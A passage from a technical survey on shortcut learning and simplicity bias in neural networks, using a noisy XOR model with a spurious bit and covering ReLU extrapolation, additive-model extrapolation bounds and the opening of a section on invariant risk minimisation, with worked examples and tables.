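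Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone carries any information about the label. A weighted sum of the two is right half the time at best, because (x₁, x₂) and (−x₁, −x₂) have the same label but give outputs of opposite sign. With an intercept, a hand-picked rule can get three of the four combinations right, for example the sign of 1 − x₁ − x₂. But least squares gives both bits a weight of zero, with or without an intercept, because they are uncorrelated with the label, with the shortcut and with each other. Giving such features zero weight kept linear models from using uninformative backgrounds, but here it excludes the two bits that determine the label.

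Least squares gives the shortcut a weight of 1 − 2λ, and logistic regression gives it a weight of log((1 − λ)/λ). With λ = 0.1, these weights are 0.8 and 2.2. Both models predict x₃, so they classify 90% of all examples correctly but get every minority example wrong. The best linear rule with an intercept would reach only 92.5%, by getting one of the four kinds of minority example right.

A model that is linear in its parameters but not in its inputs can include the product x₁x₂ as a feature. But 100 bits form 4,950 pairs, and the model must find the one that matters. Glasgow (2023) notes in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the neural tangent kernel (NTK) needs about d² examples to learn XOR from d input bits. Glasgow proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained by ordinary minibatch SGD needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is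 no shortcut.

### A network that computes XOR

Four ReLU neurons are enough to compute the label:

f(x) = ½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)].

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

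Each neuron responds to one combination of the two bits. The shortcut has no weight, so the network classifies both majority and minority examples correctly.

### Simplicity bias

Researchers had already observed that neural networks often rely on an easy feature when a harder one would work better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) made this tendency precise by measuring a feature's simplicity as the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. A linear feature needs one piece and XOR needs two.

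The theorem concerns inputs with two perfectly predictive coordinates and many noisy ones. One predictive coordinate separates the classes linearly. The other is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other, so a single threshold on it cannot separate them. After a constant number of gradient steps, a ReLU network's weights on the linear coordinate have grown by a factor of about √d, while its weights on the non-linear coordinate have barely changed.

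In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image consisted of a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and both halves indicated the label. Shuffling the photographs between images did not change the networks' predictions, although a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. In another experiment, networks used a linear feature that was 95% accurate instead of several complex features that were 100% accurate. The same networks learned the complex features perfectly once the linear one was removed.

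Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, objected that such work relied on semi-synthetic datasets because it lacked a general definition of a feature. They proposed a rigorous definition of the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, instead measured a feature's complexity by how long gradient-based training takes to learn it. Many of their tasks use parities, which are products of several bits. Typically, the shortcut is a product of 4 bits and the core feature a product of 10. They found that simpler shortcuts and stronger correlations delay the learning of the core feature, and that even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature causes some delay.

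Qiu and colleagues analysed separate stages of training under assumptions about how each stage begins. LaBonte and Muthukumar used simpler features, a single bit and a product of two bits, and analysed the training of both layers of the network from random starting weights to the final error rates.

### How the shortcut gets ahead

Their network has p neurons and no biases:

h(x) = (1/p) Σ aₖ ReLU(wₖ·x).

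Each vector of hidden weights starts with a random direction and a small length θ, and each output weight aₖ starts at +θ or −θ. SGD minimises the logistic loss, using a fresh batch of examples at every step.

While the outputs are close to zero, all examples count equally. An example on which a neuron is active then changes the neuron's hidden weights by ηayx, where η is the step size. A neuron is active for about half of the examples, so its shortcut weight changes on average by

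ηa(½ − λ)

per step. With λ = 0.1 this is 0.4ηa.

The XOR weight grows more slowly. For a positive neuron, the useful direction is x₁ − x₂. The inputs (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) both have the label +1 and push the weight in opposite directions, so they cancel unless the neuron is active more often for one of them. That happens only if the XOR weight already affects whether the neuron is active. The average growth of the XOR weight is

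η|a| (√2/4) × P(the XOR bits decide whether the neuron is active).

With d = 100 and typical starting weights, the probability is about 11%, so the growth is 0.04η|a|, a tenth of the shortcut's. In general, the shortcut initially grows faster by a factor of order √d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar divide this early period into two phases. In Phase Ia, each shortcut weight acquires the same sign as its neuron's output weight. About half of the neurons start with opposite signs, so their shortcut weights must cross zero. At d = 100 and η = 0.05, a typical shortcut weight starts 0.1θ from zero and moves 0.02θ per step, so this takes about five steps. Every neuron then moves the output towards x₃, because neurons with positive output weights respond more to x₃ = +1 and raise the output, while those with negative output weights respond more to x₃ = −1 and lower it.

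In Phase Ib, the shortcut weight grows exponentially, because the hidden and output weights each grow faster as the other gets larger. The phase takes on the order of (log log d)/η steps. The XOR weight can also grow exponentially, but it starts much smaller. By the end of this phase, the network predicts x₃ for nearly every input. The margin of a majority example is proportional to the square of the shortcut weight, and the margin of a minority example is about equally large but negative.

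### How large margins hold back the XOR feature

The logistic loss gives an example with margin γ a gradient proportional to σ(−γ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). In Phase II, which covers most of the training, the majority margins become large and the majority's gradients shrink. If g is the size of a typical margin, the shortcut weight grows in proportion to

1 − λ − σ(g).

Growth therefore stops when g reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the output that logistic regression would give. With λ = 0.1, each majority example then has a gradient factor of 0.1 and each minority example a factor of 0.9. The average factor is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 at the start of training, so the XOR feature has 36% of its original gradient available. Qiu and colleagues derived the general ratio, which is 4λ(1 − λ) in this notation and falls to 4% when λ = 0.01. Both groups contribute little to the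 gradient, the majority because the network already classifies it correctly and the minority because it is rare.

The gates reduce the XOR gradient further. Once the shortcut weight dominates a neuron, x₃ determines whether the neuron is active, and the XOR bits rarely change this. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that both contributions to the XOR weight's growth become exponentially small in the square of the shortcut weight.

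### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − d^(−C) for a large constant C, the trained network has accuracy of at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority group and at most d^(−C) on the minority group. The training time is of order (log d)/η if the starting weights are polynomially small in d, and shorter by a factor of log log d if the weights are only polylogarithmically small.

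The theorem requires the minority share λ to go to zero faster than 1/log d and also restricts the other training parameters. The table evaluates the main conditions at d = 100, with C and the unspecified constants set to 1, and compares them with the simulation that LaBonte and Muthukumar ran at that size.

| Quantity | Main condition | Bound at d = 100 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share λ | far below 1/log d | 0.22 | 0.1 |
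| Step size η | far below 1/log³ d | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Starting scale θ | far below 1/log^(5C) d | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Width p | far above log⁵ d | 2,071 | 10 |
| Batch size | far above d log⁶(d)/θ² | 9.5 billion | 5,000 |

The simulation meets only the first of these conditions, yet the phases appeared in the predicted order. Some shortcut weights first passed through zero. The shortcut weights then grew exponentially and later more slowly, and the XOR weights remained small. The mechanism therefore seems to work under much weaker conditions than the proof requires.

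The condition on λ comes from Phase II. The proof covers training until the typical margin is about log log d, and the shortcut weight keeps growing up to that point only if e^(−log log d) = 1/log d exceeds λ. The Phase I analysis also holds when λ is constant.

The theorem holds even when there are many minority examples. A share of 1/log² d satisfies the condition, and a batch of the required size would still contain many of them. The theorem also does not depend on having too little data to learn XOR itself. When the starting weights are only polylogarithmically small, the network is trained on as many examples as Glasgow's network needs to learn XOR without a shortcut, up to logarithmic factors, and it is trained on even more when they are polynomially small.

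The result concerns a particular moment in training. With fresh examples and any fixed λ above zero, a network that computes XOR can bring its loss to zero but one that follows the shortcut cannot, so longer training could still change the outcome.

### When the minority share stays constant

In further simulations with larger values of λ, the network eventually learned XOR. Several neurons acquired large XOR weights around step 500. The minority group's margins went from negative to positive, and the network classified both groups perfectly by the end. It also kept part of its shortcut weight. The neurons split into two subnetworks, one with large XOR weights and small shortcut weights and the other with the reverse. The XOR subnetwork was larger when λ was larger.

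LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the shortcut weight overshoots the point where its growth stops and then declines, which allows the XOR feature to grow. In their own simplified calculation, however, the shortcut weight approaches this point steadily from below, and a step size of 0.05 is far too small to jump past it. A likelier cause of the decline, given in a remark in their appendix, is that a growing XOR weight pushes the shortcut weight down.

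The simplified calculation follows a single neuron with both kinds of weight. Starting from the shortcut's equilibrium, the XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by η. The last column of the table shows how long an XOR weight of 0.001, a typical starting value in the simulations, takes to overtake the shortcut weight when η = 0.05.

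| λ | Growth rate R | Steps until XOR overtakes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 1,690 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 320 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 660 |

The first three rows fit the idea that a very small minority delays XOR. In the later rows, however, XOR becomes slower to learn as the shortcut becomes less informative, which makes little sense. The calculation sets the neuron's output weight equal to its shortcut weight, so a weak shortcut slows learning in the whole neuron. It also treats an upper bound on the XOR weight's growth as its actual growth. The formula shows why XOR can eventually overtake the shortcut, but the simulations are better evidence of when it does.

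### Whether core and spurious features share neurons

Qiu and colleagues had earlier found separate subnetworks in parity tasks and in tasks with a more gradual structure. Almost all neurons that learned the shortcut continued to encode it, while other neurons slowly developed weights on the core bits. When 90% of the examples agreed with the shortcut, the network kept it even with regularisation. When only about 60% agreed, the shortcut faded as the network learned the core feature.

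For image tasks, Qiu and colleagues tested indirectly whether core and spurious features use separate neurons. They retrained the last layer twice, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Few neurons had large weights both times, which suggests that the two features are mostly separate in the final representation. The test cannot show whether the features share neurons in earlier layers. Qiu and colleagues also point out that core and spurious features are completely separate in their synthetic data, which may not be true of real data.

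Other studies have not settled whether networks learn the core feature and the shortcut in separate neurons or shared ones. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, assume that core and shortcut subnetworks already exist early in training, and conclude from this that full-batch gradient descent mainly trains the shortcut subnetwork and minibatch SGD the core one. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem need not conflict with this, because it uses batches so large that SGD behaves almost like full-batch descent. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* defines scores for how strongly a neuron responds to the true class and to the spurious label. The study averages the class scores over all neurons, so its results cannot distinguish separate neurons from shared ones. Plotting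 each neuron's two scores against each other would do so.

The separation seems to contradict feature contamination, in which core and background features accumulate in the same neurons. A neuron in the ideal XOR network is active for only one class, which is the activation asymmetry that Zhang and colleagues describe. The shortcut equals +1 for most positive examples, so we would expect it to gain weight in a positive XOR neuron.

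The gradient formula suggests why this need not happen. By the time XOR neurons emerge, the majority examples have large margins. At the shortcut's equilibrium with λ = 0.1, the majority pushes the shortcut weight up in proportion to 0.9 × 0.1, and the minority pushes it down in proportion to 0.1 × 0.9. These cancel, so an XOR neuron formed then gains no shortcut weight on average.

This balance would not stop the neuron from picking up an uninformative background feature with a positive mean, because majority and minority examples of the neuron's own class would both increase its weight on that feature. The XOR model contains no such feature, since its irrelevant bits average zero. A network could therefore keep its shortcut in separate neurons and still have XOR neurons that put weight on the background. Giving some of the irrelevant bits a positive mean would test this.

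The distinction also matters when repairing a trained network. Retraining the last layer can reduce the influence of a separate shortcut subnetwork, but it cannot remove a background feature from within a neuron.

### What this means for Just Train Twice

Some robustness methods find the minority group by using the fact that models learn shortcuts early in training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed a two-stage method. The first stage trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples it misclassifies. The second trains a new model on data in which these examples appear several times. The method needs group labels only for a small validation set, used to choose the number of steps, the number of copies and other settings.

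On four image and text datasets, it raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ordinary training and lowered overall accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain closed 75% of the gap to a method that uses group labels for the whole training set.

The XOR model suits this approach because, after Phase I, the network misclassifies nearly all of the minority and almost none of the majority. If λ = 0.1, including each misclassified example nine times makes the two groups equally large. The shortcut then carries no information about the label, and the second network is trained on the ordinary XOR problem, which Glasgow showed SGD can solve.

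LaBonte and Muthukumar conclude that the first stage must last at least as long as Phase I. An untrained network misclassifies about half of each group, so copying its errors would leave the minority share unchanged. The first stage can also last too long if λ is constant, because a network that has learned XOR makes no errors to copy. Liu and colleagues limit the number of steps partly to avoid an empty set of errors.

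The theorem supports the method's main assumption only where the network learns the shortcut well before the core feature. Qiu and colleagues constructed a counterexample from staircase functions, which depend on sums such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The easy terms help a network learn the harder ones, and Qiu and colleagues consider the resulting training curves more typical of real data than those of parities. When the shortcut was a 7-term staircase and the core feature was a 14-term staircase, the network learned both at once.

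The Jaccard score measured how closely the misclassified examples matched the true minority group, by dividing the number of examples in both sets by the number in either. The method identified the minority group well in the parity task, but its score never reached 0.5 in the staircase task or a harder image task.

An imperfect match can still help in principle. If the misclassified set contained the whole minority and an equal number of majority examples, the score would be 0.5. Training on nine copies of each misclassified example would raise the minority share from 10% to 35% and reduce the shortcut's initial growth rate, ½ − λ, from 0.40 to 0.15. However, Qiu and colleagues found that copying the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy in the harder tasks. They argue that this weakness does not show up on the usual benchmarks because the shortcuts there are much simpler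 than the core features.

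## Predicting beyond the range of the training data

In the XOR model, every combination of the first three bits occurs in training, even if some are rare. In other problems, test inputs can lie outside the support of the training distribution, the region where training inputs can occur. For example, the background shift that exposes feature contamination includes background strengths below zero, which never occur in training. Predicting outside the support is called extrapolation. Its success depends on whether the fitted function continues there in the same way as the true function.

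### Linear regression outside the training range

Suppose the true function is linear, g(x) = β·x, with d input features and no label noise. If the training inputs span the d-dimensional input space, least squares recovers the function everywhere, even if those inputs all lie in a small region.

With noisy labels, a small error in the fitted slope causes a prediction error that grows with distance from the centre of the training inputs. If 100 inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3 and the label noise has a standard deviation of 1, the fitted line has a standard error of 0.1 at x = 0, 0.36 at x = 6 and 3.5 at x = 60.

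If the training inputs do not span the space, the error can grow even without noise. Suppose the true function is 2x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training. The least-squares solution with the smallest weights is x₁ + x₂, which fits the training data perfectly. At the input (t, −t) it predicts 0, but the correct value is 2t.

A wrong functional form has a similar effect. The best straight-line fit to x² on the interval from −3 to 3 is the constant 3, so its error at x = 6 is 33.

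### Why a ReLU network continues in a straight line

Consider the inputs x = tv along a ray from the origin, where v is a direction of length 1 and t is the distance. A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation

t(w·v) + b.

Along a straight line through the input space, the input to each neuron in a ReLU network with one hidden layer changes sign at most once as t, the position along the line, increases. After the last neuron switches on or off, the network's output is affine in t (a constant plus a slope times t). Deeper ReLU networks also eventually become affine along the line, because they divide the input space into finitely many regions and are affine within each.

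This argument does not show how far away the last switch is. A neuron with w·v = 0.001 and b = −1 switches on only at t = 1,000. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, therefore studied the functions that gradient descent learns. Their first theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the NTK regime. For each direction v there is a limiting slope β_v such that, for any step s > 0,

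| [f((t + s)v) − f(tv)]/s − β_v | = O(1/t).

The network's slope depends on the direction and on the training data. It comes within ε of its limit only at a distance of order 1/ε.

The proof treats the bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. A neuron's gate depends only on the direction of the extended input (tv, 1), which is the same as the direction of (v, 1/t). As t grows, this direction approaches that of (v, 0), and the angle between them is arctan(1/t). In the NTK regime the gates keep their random starting directions, so the share of gates that have yet to switch is this angle divided by π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The few late switches involve larger inputs, but the proof shows that their total effect on the slope also shrinks like 1/t.

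The theorem does not specify the constant in its bound, so it does not show that the network becomes linear right at the edge of the data. Xu and colleagues tested this by fitting straight lines to the predictions of trained networks along thousands of random directions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance (R²). This evidence is weaker if the stretches were short, because a straight line also explains 99.3% of the variance of x² between 3 and 6, but only 96% between 3 and 30. Their plots of trained networks also show the predictions straightening close to the training data.

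### Recovering a linear function

A ReLU network can extrapolate a linear function correctly, but it needs more varied data than linear regression does. Xu and colleagues prove that, in the NTK regime, if the training inputs include d orthogonal vectors and their negatives, the trained network equals the target function β·x everywhere.

With the ReLU kernel k, the prediction at x is a weighted sum of terms k(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ. A linear function gives xᵢ and −xᵢ opposite labels, so the two inputs can have opposite weights. Their terms then add up to a multiple of k(x, xᵢ) − k(x, −xᵢ), which is proportional to x·xᵢ and therefore linear in x. In d dimensions, d orthogonal pairs can together produce any linear function.

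Even in one dimension, it matters whether the training data includes negative inputs. Suppose a ReLU network without biases learns y = x from positive inputs only. Neurons with negative input weights output 0 for all of these inputs, so training never changes them. In the NTK limit, the network predicts 0 for every negative input, so its error at x = −5 is 5. Linear regression without an intercept would recover the function from a single example.

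The second theorem replaces the hand-picked examples with the condition that the training distribution's support contains a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. The network's prediction then converges in probability to β·x at every input as the number of examples grows. This is intuitive for a network without biases, because its output along each ray is proportional to distance from the origin, so if the output is right at one point of a ray, it is right along the whole ray.

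In experiments with networks of ordinary width, extrapolation error was small when the training data covered all directions. It was much larger when some features were always negative or one feature was constant. Linear regression would still extrapolate well with the always-negative features, because such inputs still span the space. An NTK model is linear in its parameters but lacks the extrapolation guarantee of a model that is linear in its input.

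Xu and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations are harmful partly because they leave some directions in feature space out of the training data. This happens if camels appear only in deserts, for example, and the theorem then no longer applies. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a missing direction makes an error possible but not certain.

### Non-linear targets and other activation functions

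Outside the training range, a ReLU network can match only functions that are almost linear along rays from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, |x₁| + … + |x_d|, which is linear along every ray from the origin, though not linear overall.

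Networks with activation functions other than ReLU extrapolated well when the activation function resembled the target. Tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions well if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate the other targets well. Networks with a squared activation extrapolated quadratic functions well with one hidden layer but not with three, because squaring three times can produce polynomials of degree eight. These results are experimental, and the theorems cover only ReLU networks.

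Designers can also build the non-linear part of a task into the model, leaving only a linear part to learn. For example, the shortest distance to a node in a road network can be found by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road, then taking the minimum. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes. When the architecture took the minimum over neighbours, the trained part only had to add two numbers, and the model extrapolated well. It extrapolated worse when the architecture summed over neighbours, because the trained part then had to learn a non-linear function.

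Changing the inputs had a similar effect. A model of bodies moving under gravity made better predictions for unseen masses and distances when it received each pair's mass and distance already combined as in Newton's law, even though this added no information. The researchers proved the general idea only for a simplified network that finds the largest number of links at any node in a graph, so the other cases only illustrate it.

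### Fitting x² with straight pieces

Accuracy within the training range does not ensure good extrapolation. For example, a model can approximate x² between −3 and 3 by joining points on the curve, spaced h apart in x, with straight lines and extending the last line to the right. Its largest error inside the interval is h²/4. The last line has slope 6 − h, so at x = 6 the model predicts 9 + 3(6 − h) = 27 − 3h, while the correct value is 36.

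| Number of pieces | Width h | Largest error between −3 and 3 | Prediction at x = 6 | Error at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 18 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 26.7 | 9.3 |

Going from 2 pieces to 60 reduces the largest in-distribution error by a factor of 900, but it only halves the error at x = 6. For any x above 3, the error is (x − 3)² + h(x − 3), where h is the width of each piece. Using more pieces makes h smaller, which reduces the second term but not the first.

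A network could also end with a very short piece of slope 9, which would hardly affect the fit and would give the correct value at x = 6. But the training data provide no reason to prefer that slope, and the network's prediction at x = 7 would be wrong by 4.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compared trained networks with these limits. For a function with second derivative f″, lines through the sample points have an error of up to f″h²/8, which is the h²/4 above for x². Shifting each line to balance its errors halves this to f″h²/16, the lowest limit possible with pieces of equal width. Both formulas are standard mathematics. In 24 training runs on x², the networks' largest errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the lower limit, and only one run did better than lines through the samples.

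In networks with 12 hidden neurons, increasing the number of training examples of x² from 5 to 150 raised the number of breakpoints used only from 10 to 12, but reduced the error from 0.399 to 0.052. More data therefore helped mainly by improving the positions of the breakpoints, and could not make the outermost pieces curve.

Smooth activation functions do not necessarily avoid the problem. Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network's error grew on both sides of the training range, even though GELU itself approaches zero on one side and grows almost linearly on the other. A likely reason is that a network contains neurons with positive and negative weights, so some neurons' outputs grow in each direction.

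They conclude much more broadly from such cases that a model generalises out of distribution only if it computes a representation "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. They argue for this criterion but don't prove it. If generalising means being exactly right at every input, the criterion is close to a definition. But many applications don't need exact predictions. The 60-piece fit is wrong by only 0.02 at x = 3.1. At x = 6, the 6-piece fit predicts 24 instead of 36, but a classifier using that prediction would still correctly decide that x² exceeds 20.

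In one illustration, which used an oscillating function of distance from the origin, a model that had recovered the exact rule could identify the 56.3% of distant queries whose answers the training data determined. Ensembles of neural networks were confidently wrong on the same queries. This shows the advantage of knowing the right rule in one constructed task, but not how to find the rule in others.

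### A guarantee for additive models

Non-linear models can have guarantees similar to those of linear regression if their form is restricted. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, studied additive models,

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d),

where each fᵢ can be any function of its own feature with a finite mean square. The effect of one feature cannot depend on the value of another.

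They assume that each feature's marginal distribution (its distribution considered alone) is the same in training and test, but that the joint distribution may change. In their example, a model learns to predict lightning on the west coast of the United States and is then tested on data from the east coast. Temperature and rainfall have similar ranges on both coasts, but their joint distribution differs because rain falls mostly in winter on the west coast and doesn't on the east coast.

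To measure extrapolation, Dong and Ma compare two functions f and g from the same class, such as the trained model and the truth. They define

τ = the largest possible value of E_test[(f − g)²] / E_train[(f − g)²].

If τ is small, functions that nearly agree in training must also nearly agree at test. When every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution and the marginals match, they prove that

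τ ≤ d/λ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix in training.

For two features with correlation ρ, λ equals 1 − |ρ| and the proof is short. Let e₁(x₁) and e₂(x₂) be the errors of the two component functions, both with mean zero. For normal variables, no function of x₁ can correlate more strongly with a function of x₂ than |ρ|. The two errors can therefore cancel only partly in training, and the mean squared error there is at least (1 − |ρ|)(E[e₁²] + E[e₂²]). The mean squared error at test is at most 2(E[e₁²] + E[e₂²]), because the marginals have not changed. Test error is therefore at most 2/(1 − |ρ|) times training error.

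If the training correlation is 0.9, this bound is 20. For a linear model, the worst ratio when the correlation flips to −0.9 is 19. Allowing arbitrary curves for the individual features therefore increases the worst ratio only slightly in this setting.

A second theorem divides the features into two groups and allows any interaction within a group. The input must be normally distributed with mean zero in both training and test. Each group must have the same distribution in both, and the features within it must be uncorrelated and have unit variance. Under these conditions, the bound is 2/λ. The proof does not extend to three or more groups.

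Normal distributions have positive density everywhere, so in these theorems the test inputs do not strictly leave the training support. A further theorem for discrete features does cover unseen combinations. Suppose training contains cows on grass, cows on sand and camels on sand, in equal numbers, but no camels on grass. An additive function must satisfy

f(camel, grass) = f(camel, sand) + f(cow, grass) − f(cow, sand),

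so the three known values determine the fourth. On the unseen combination, the mean squared error can be at most 9 times the training error. The theorem's general bound gives 12. If training contained only cows on grass and camels on sand, nothing would link the two, and the model's output for the other combinations would be arbitrary. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the observed combinations do not split into separate blocks.

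This guarantee also requires the true function to be at least approximately additive, which XOR is not. Suppose an additive model is trained on three of the four combinations of the first two bits, with the label −1 for (−1, −1) and +1 for the two mixed pairs. It then predicts 1 + 1 − (−1) = 3 for (+1, +1), where the correct label is −1.

Small departures from additivity can matter too. If the best additive function has a mean squared error of ε, averaged over training and test, Dong and Ma bound the test error by

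(8τ + 4)ε + 4τ × (training error).

With τ = 20, the factor in front of ε is 164. The theorem also doesn't cover the background shift that Zhang and colleagues used, because that shift changes the marginals.

In a simulation where the true function was additive, an additive pair of neural networks had an ID loss of 0.00100 and an OOD loss of 0.00118. A single unrestricted network had almost the same ID loss, 0.00105, but an OOD loss of 0.01235. The unrestricted network could represent every function that the additive pair could, so its larger OOD error came from the solution that training selected. The simulation's design favours the additive pair, which has the same form as the true function.

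### Why unrestricted networks lack this guarantee

Dong and Ma also proved that no such bound is possible for the class of all ReLU networks with one hidden layer if some test inputs lie at a distance from the training support. They consider inputs of length 1. Let u be a test input with no training input closer than δ. The neuron

ReLU(u·x − 1 + δ²/2)

is active only for inputs within distance δ of u, because |x − u|² = 2 − 2u·x. Adding this neuron to a network, with any output weight, leaves every training prediction unchanged and can alter the prediction at u by any amount. The ratio τ is therefore infinite.

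This result concerns the functions a network can represent. A neuron that is inactive on the entire training set receives no gradient, so gradient descent cannot create a large spike at u. Xu and colleagues show that wide networks instead continue smoothly in a straight line. Training can therefore rule out the worst solutions, but the one it selects may still be wrong, as with x².

Other methods replace additivity with different assumptions. *Engression* (2023), which calls the theory of non-linear extrapolation "quite limited", assumes that the function is monotone and that noise enters before the non-linear function is applied. *Progression* (2024) makes assumptions about the distributions of inputs and noise, and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values, to approximate the relation between inputs and output at the edge of the data. It also notes that no single method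 is best for all applications.

### What the training range can reveal

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, asked when training data can show which continuation is correct. Their first example compares sin x with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9. The two differ by at most 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is nearly 800.

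They prove a limit on any method that uses n noisy examples from the training range to choose between two such functions. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions over this range, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. For at least one of the two functions, the probability of choosing correctly is no more than

Φ(√n ε / 2σ).

For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 1,000 examples and σ = 0.1, no method can identify which function produced the data with more than 59% accuracy, which is hardly better than guessing. The same limit applies to cross-validation within the training range.

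The abstract makes the stronger claim that no ID criterion can reliably distinguish between such functions. The theorem supports this when the noise is large relative to √n ε. With a million examples, the limit in this case is almost 100%, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the two functions are distinguishable without noise. Only functions that agree exactly on the training range remain indistinguishable however much data one collects.

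A few examples from just outside the range can be much more informative. A second result gives the accuracy of the best test on such examples. It has the same form as the first, but uses the difference between the functions in the new region. For the sine and the polynomial, the best test would choose correctly 83% of the time with ten examples between π and π + 1, compared with at most 59% with 1,000 examples from inside the original range. The test chooses between two known candidates, so if neither is the true function, it can only pick the better of the two.

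### Feature engineering as an assumption

When the training data fit more than one continuation beyond their range, the choice of input features can determine which one a network learns. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin x between −π and π and tested it between π and 3π. With x as its input, the network had an error of 0.3% in training and 155.9% at test. With sin x and cos x as inputs, both errors were 0.3%. These features map the two ranges onto the same circle, so the test inputs no longer lie outside the training range. The example is a clear illustration but an easy task, because one of the input features, sin x, is also the target.

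The second experiment compares x² with 4^(x−1), which agree at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between, but equal 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. The training inputs lay between 1 and 2, with a noise of 0.2, and the test inputs between 2 and 10. Fitting log y against log x by least squares assumes a power law such as x², while fitting log y against x assumes an exponential such as 4^(x−1).

| Function that generated the data | Assumed form | ID error | OOD error measured against x² | OOD error measured against 4^(x−1) |
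|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | Power law | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| x² | Exponential | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | Power law | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | Exponential | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

The extrapolated values depended almost entirely on the functional form assumed. A power law fitted to data from the exponential function still gave predictions within 6% of x².

The table also weakens the claim that the choice of features leaves ID performance nearly unchanged. The correct form's ID error was about a third of the wrong form's. The root-mean-square difference between the two functions is about 0.19, nearly as large as the noise, so comparing them directly on 50 examples would identify the correct one more than 99% of the time. In this experiment, the training range contained enough information to choose the features.

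A neural network can extrapolate poorly even when its input and target are transformed so that the relation between them is linear. With log x as input and log y as target, a network had an OOD error of 83.3%, compared with 3.2% for least squares. The activation function may matter, because a tanh network's output eventually levels off, whereas a ReLU network's continues in a straight line.

Pre-trained models also have built-in assumptions. TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables, had an error of 226.2% on the sine task when given x and 0.1% when given sin x and cos x, with the same weights. TimesFM, a pre-trained forecasting model, continued the data as a sine wave with an error of about 9%, even when the data came from the Taylor polynomial. Its pre-training evidently favours periodic patterns, which helps if the true process is periodic and does harm otherwise.

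Aguilar and colleagues report similar effects of feature choice in chemistry, physics, biology and tissue images. These studies illustrate the benefit of correct features, while the theorems concern only how well data can distinguish between two given functions. All of this work assumes a single training distribution. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to recover the missing information from differences between several training environments.

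## Invariant risk minimisation with linear and non-linear representations

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that compares data from several sources to find features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, designed it to prevent neural networks from failing because of spurious correlations, but their proof that it generalises covers only linear models. Later work showed that even a linear model needs more sources than there are spurious features, and that a non-linear model can satisfy IRM's objective almost perfectly while still relying on spurious features on data from other sources.

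### Training environments and the invariance test

A training environment is a dataset collected under one set of conditions, such as one country, hospital or camera. Suppose 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% do in another's. The difference shows that the link between cows and grass is unstable. Researchers usually pool and shuffle such data, which discards this information.

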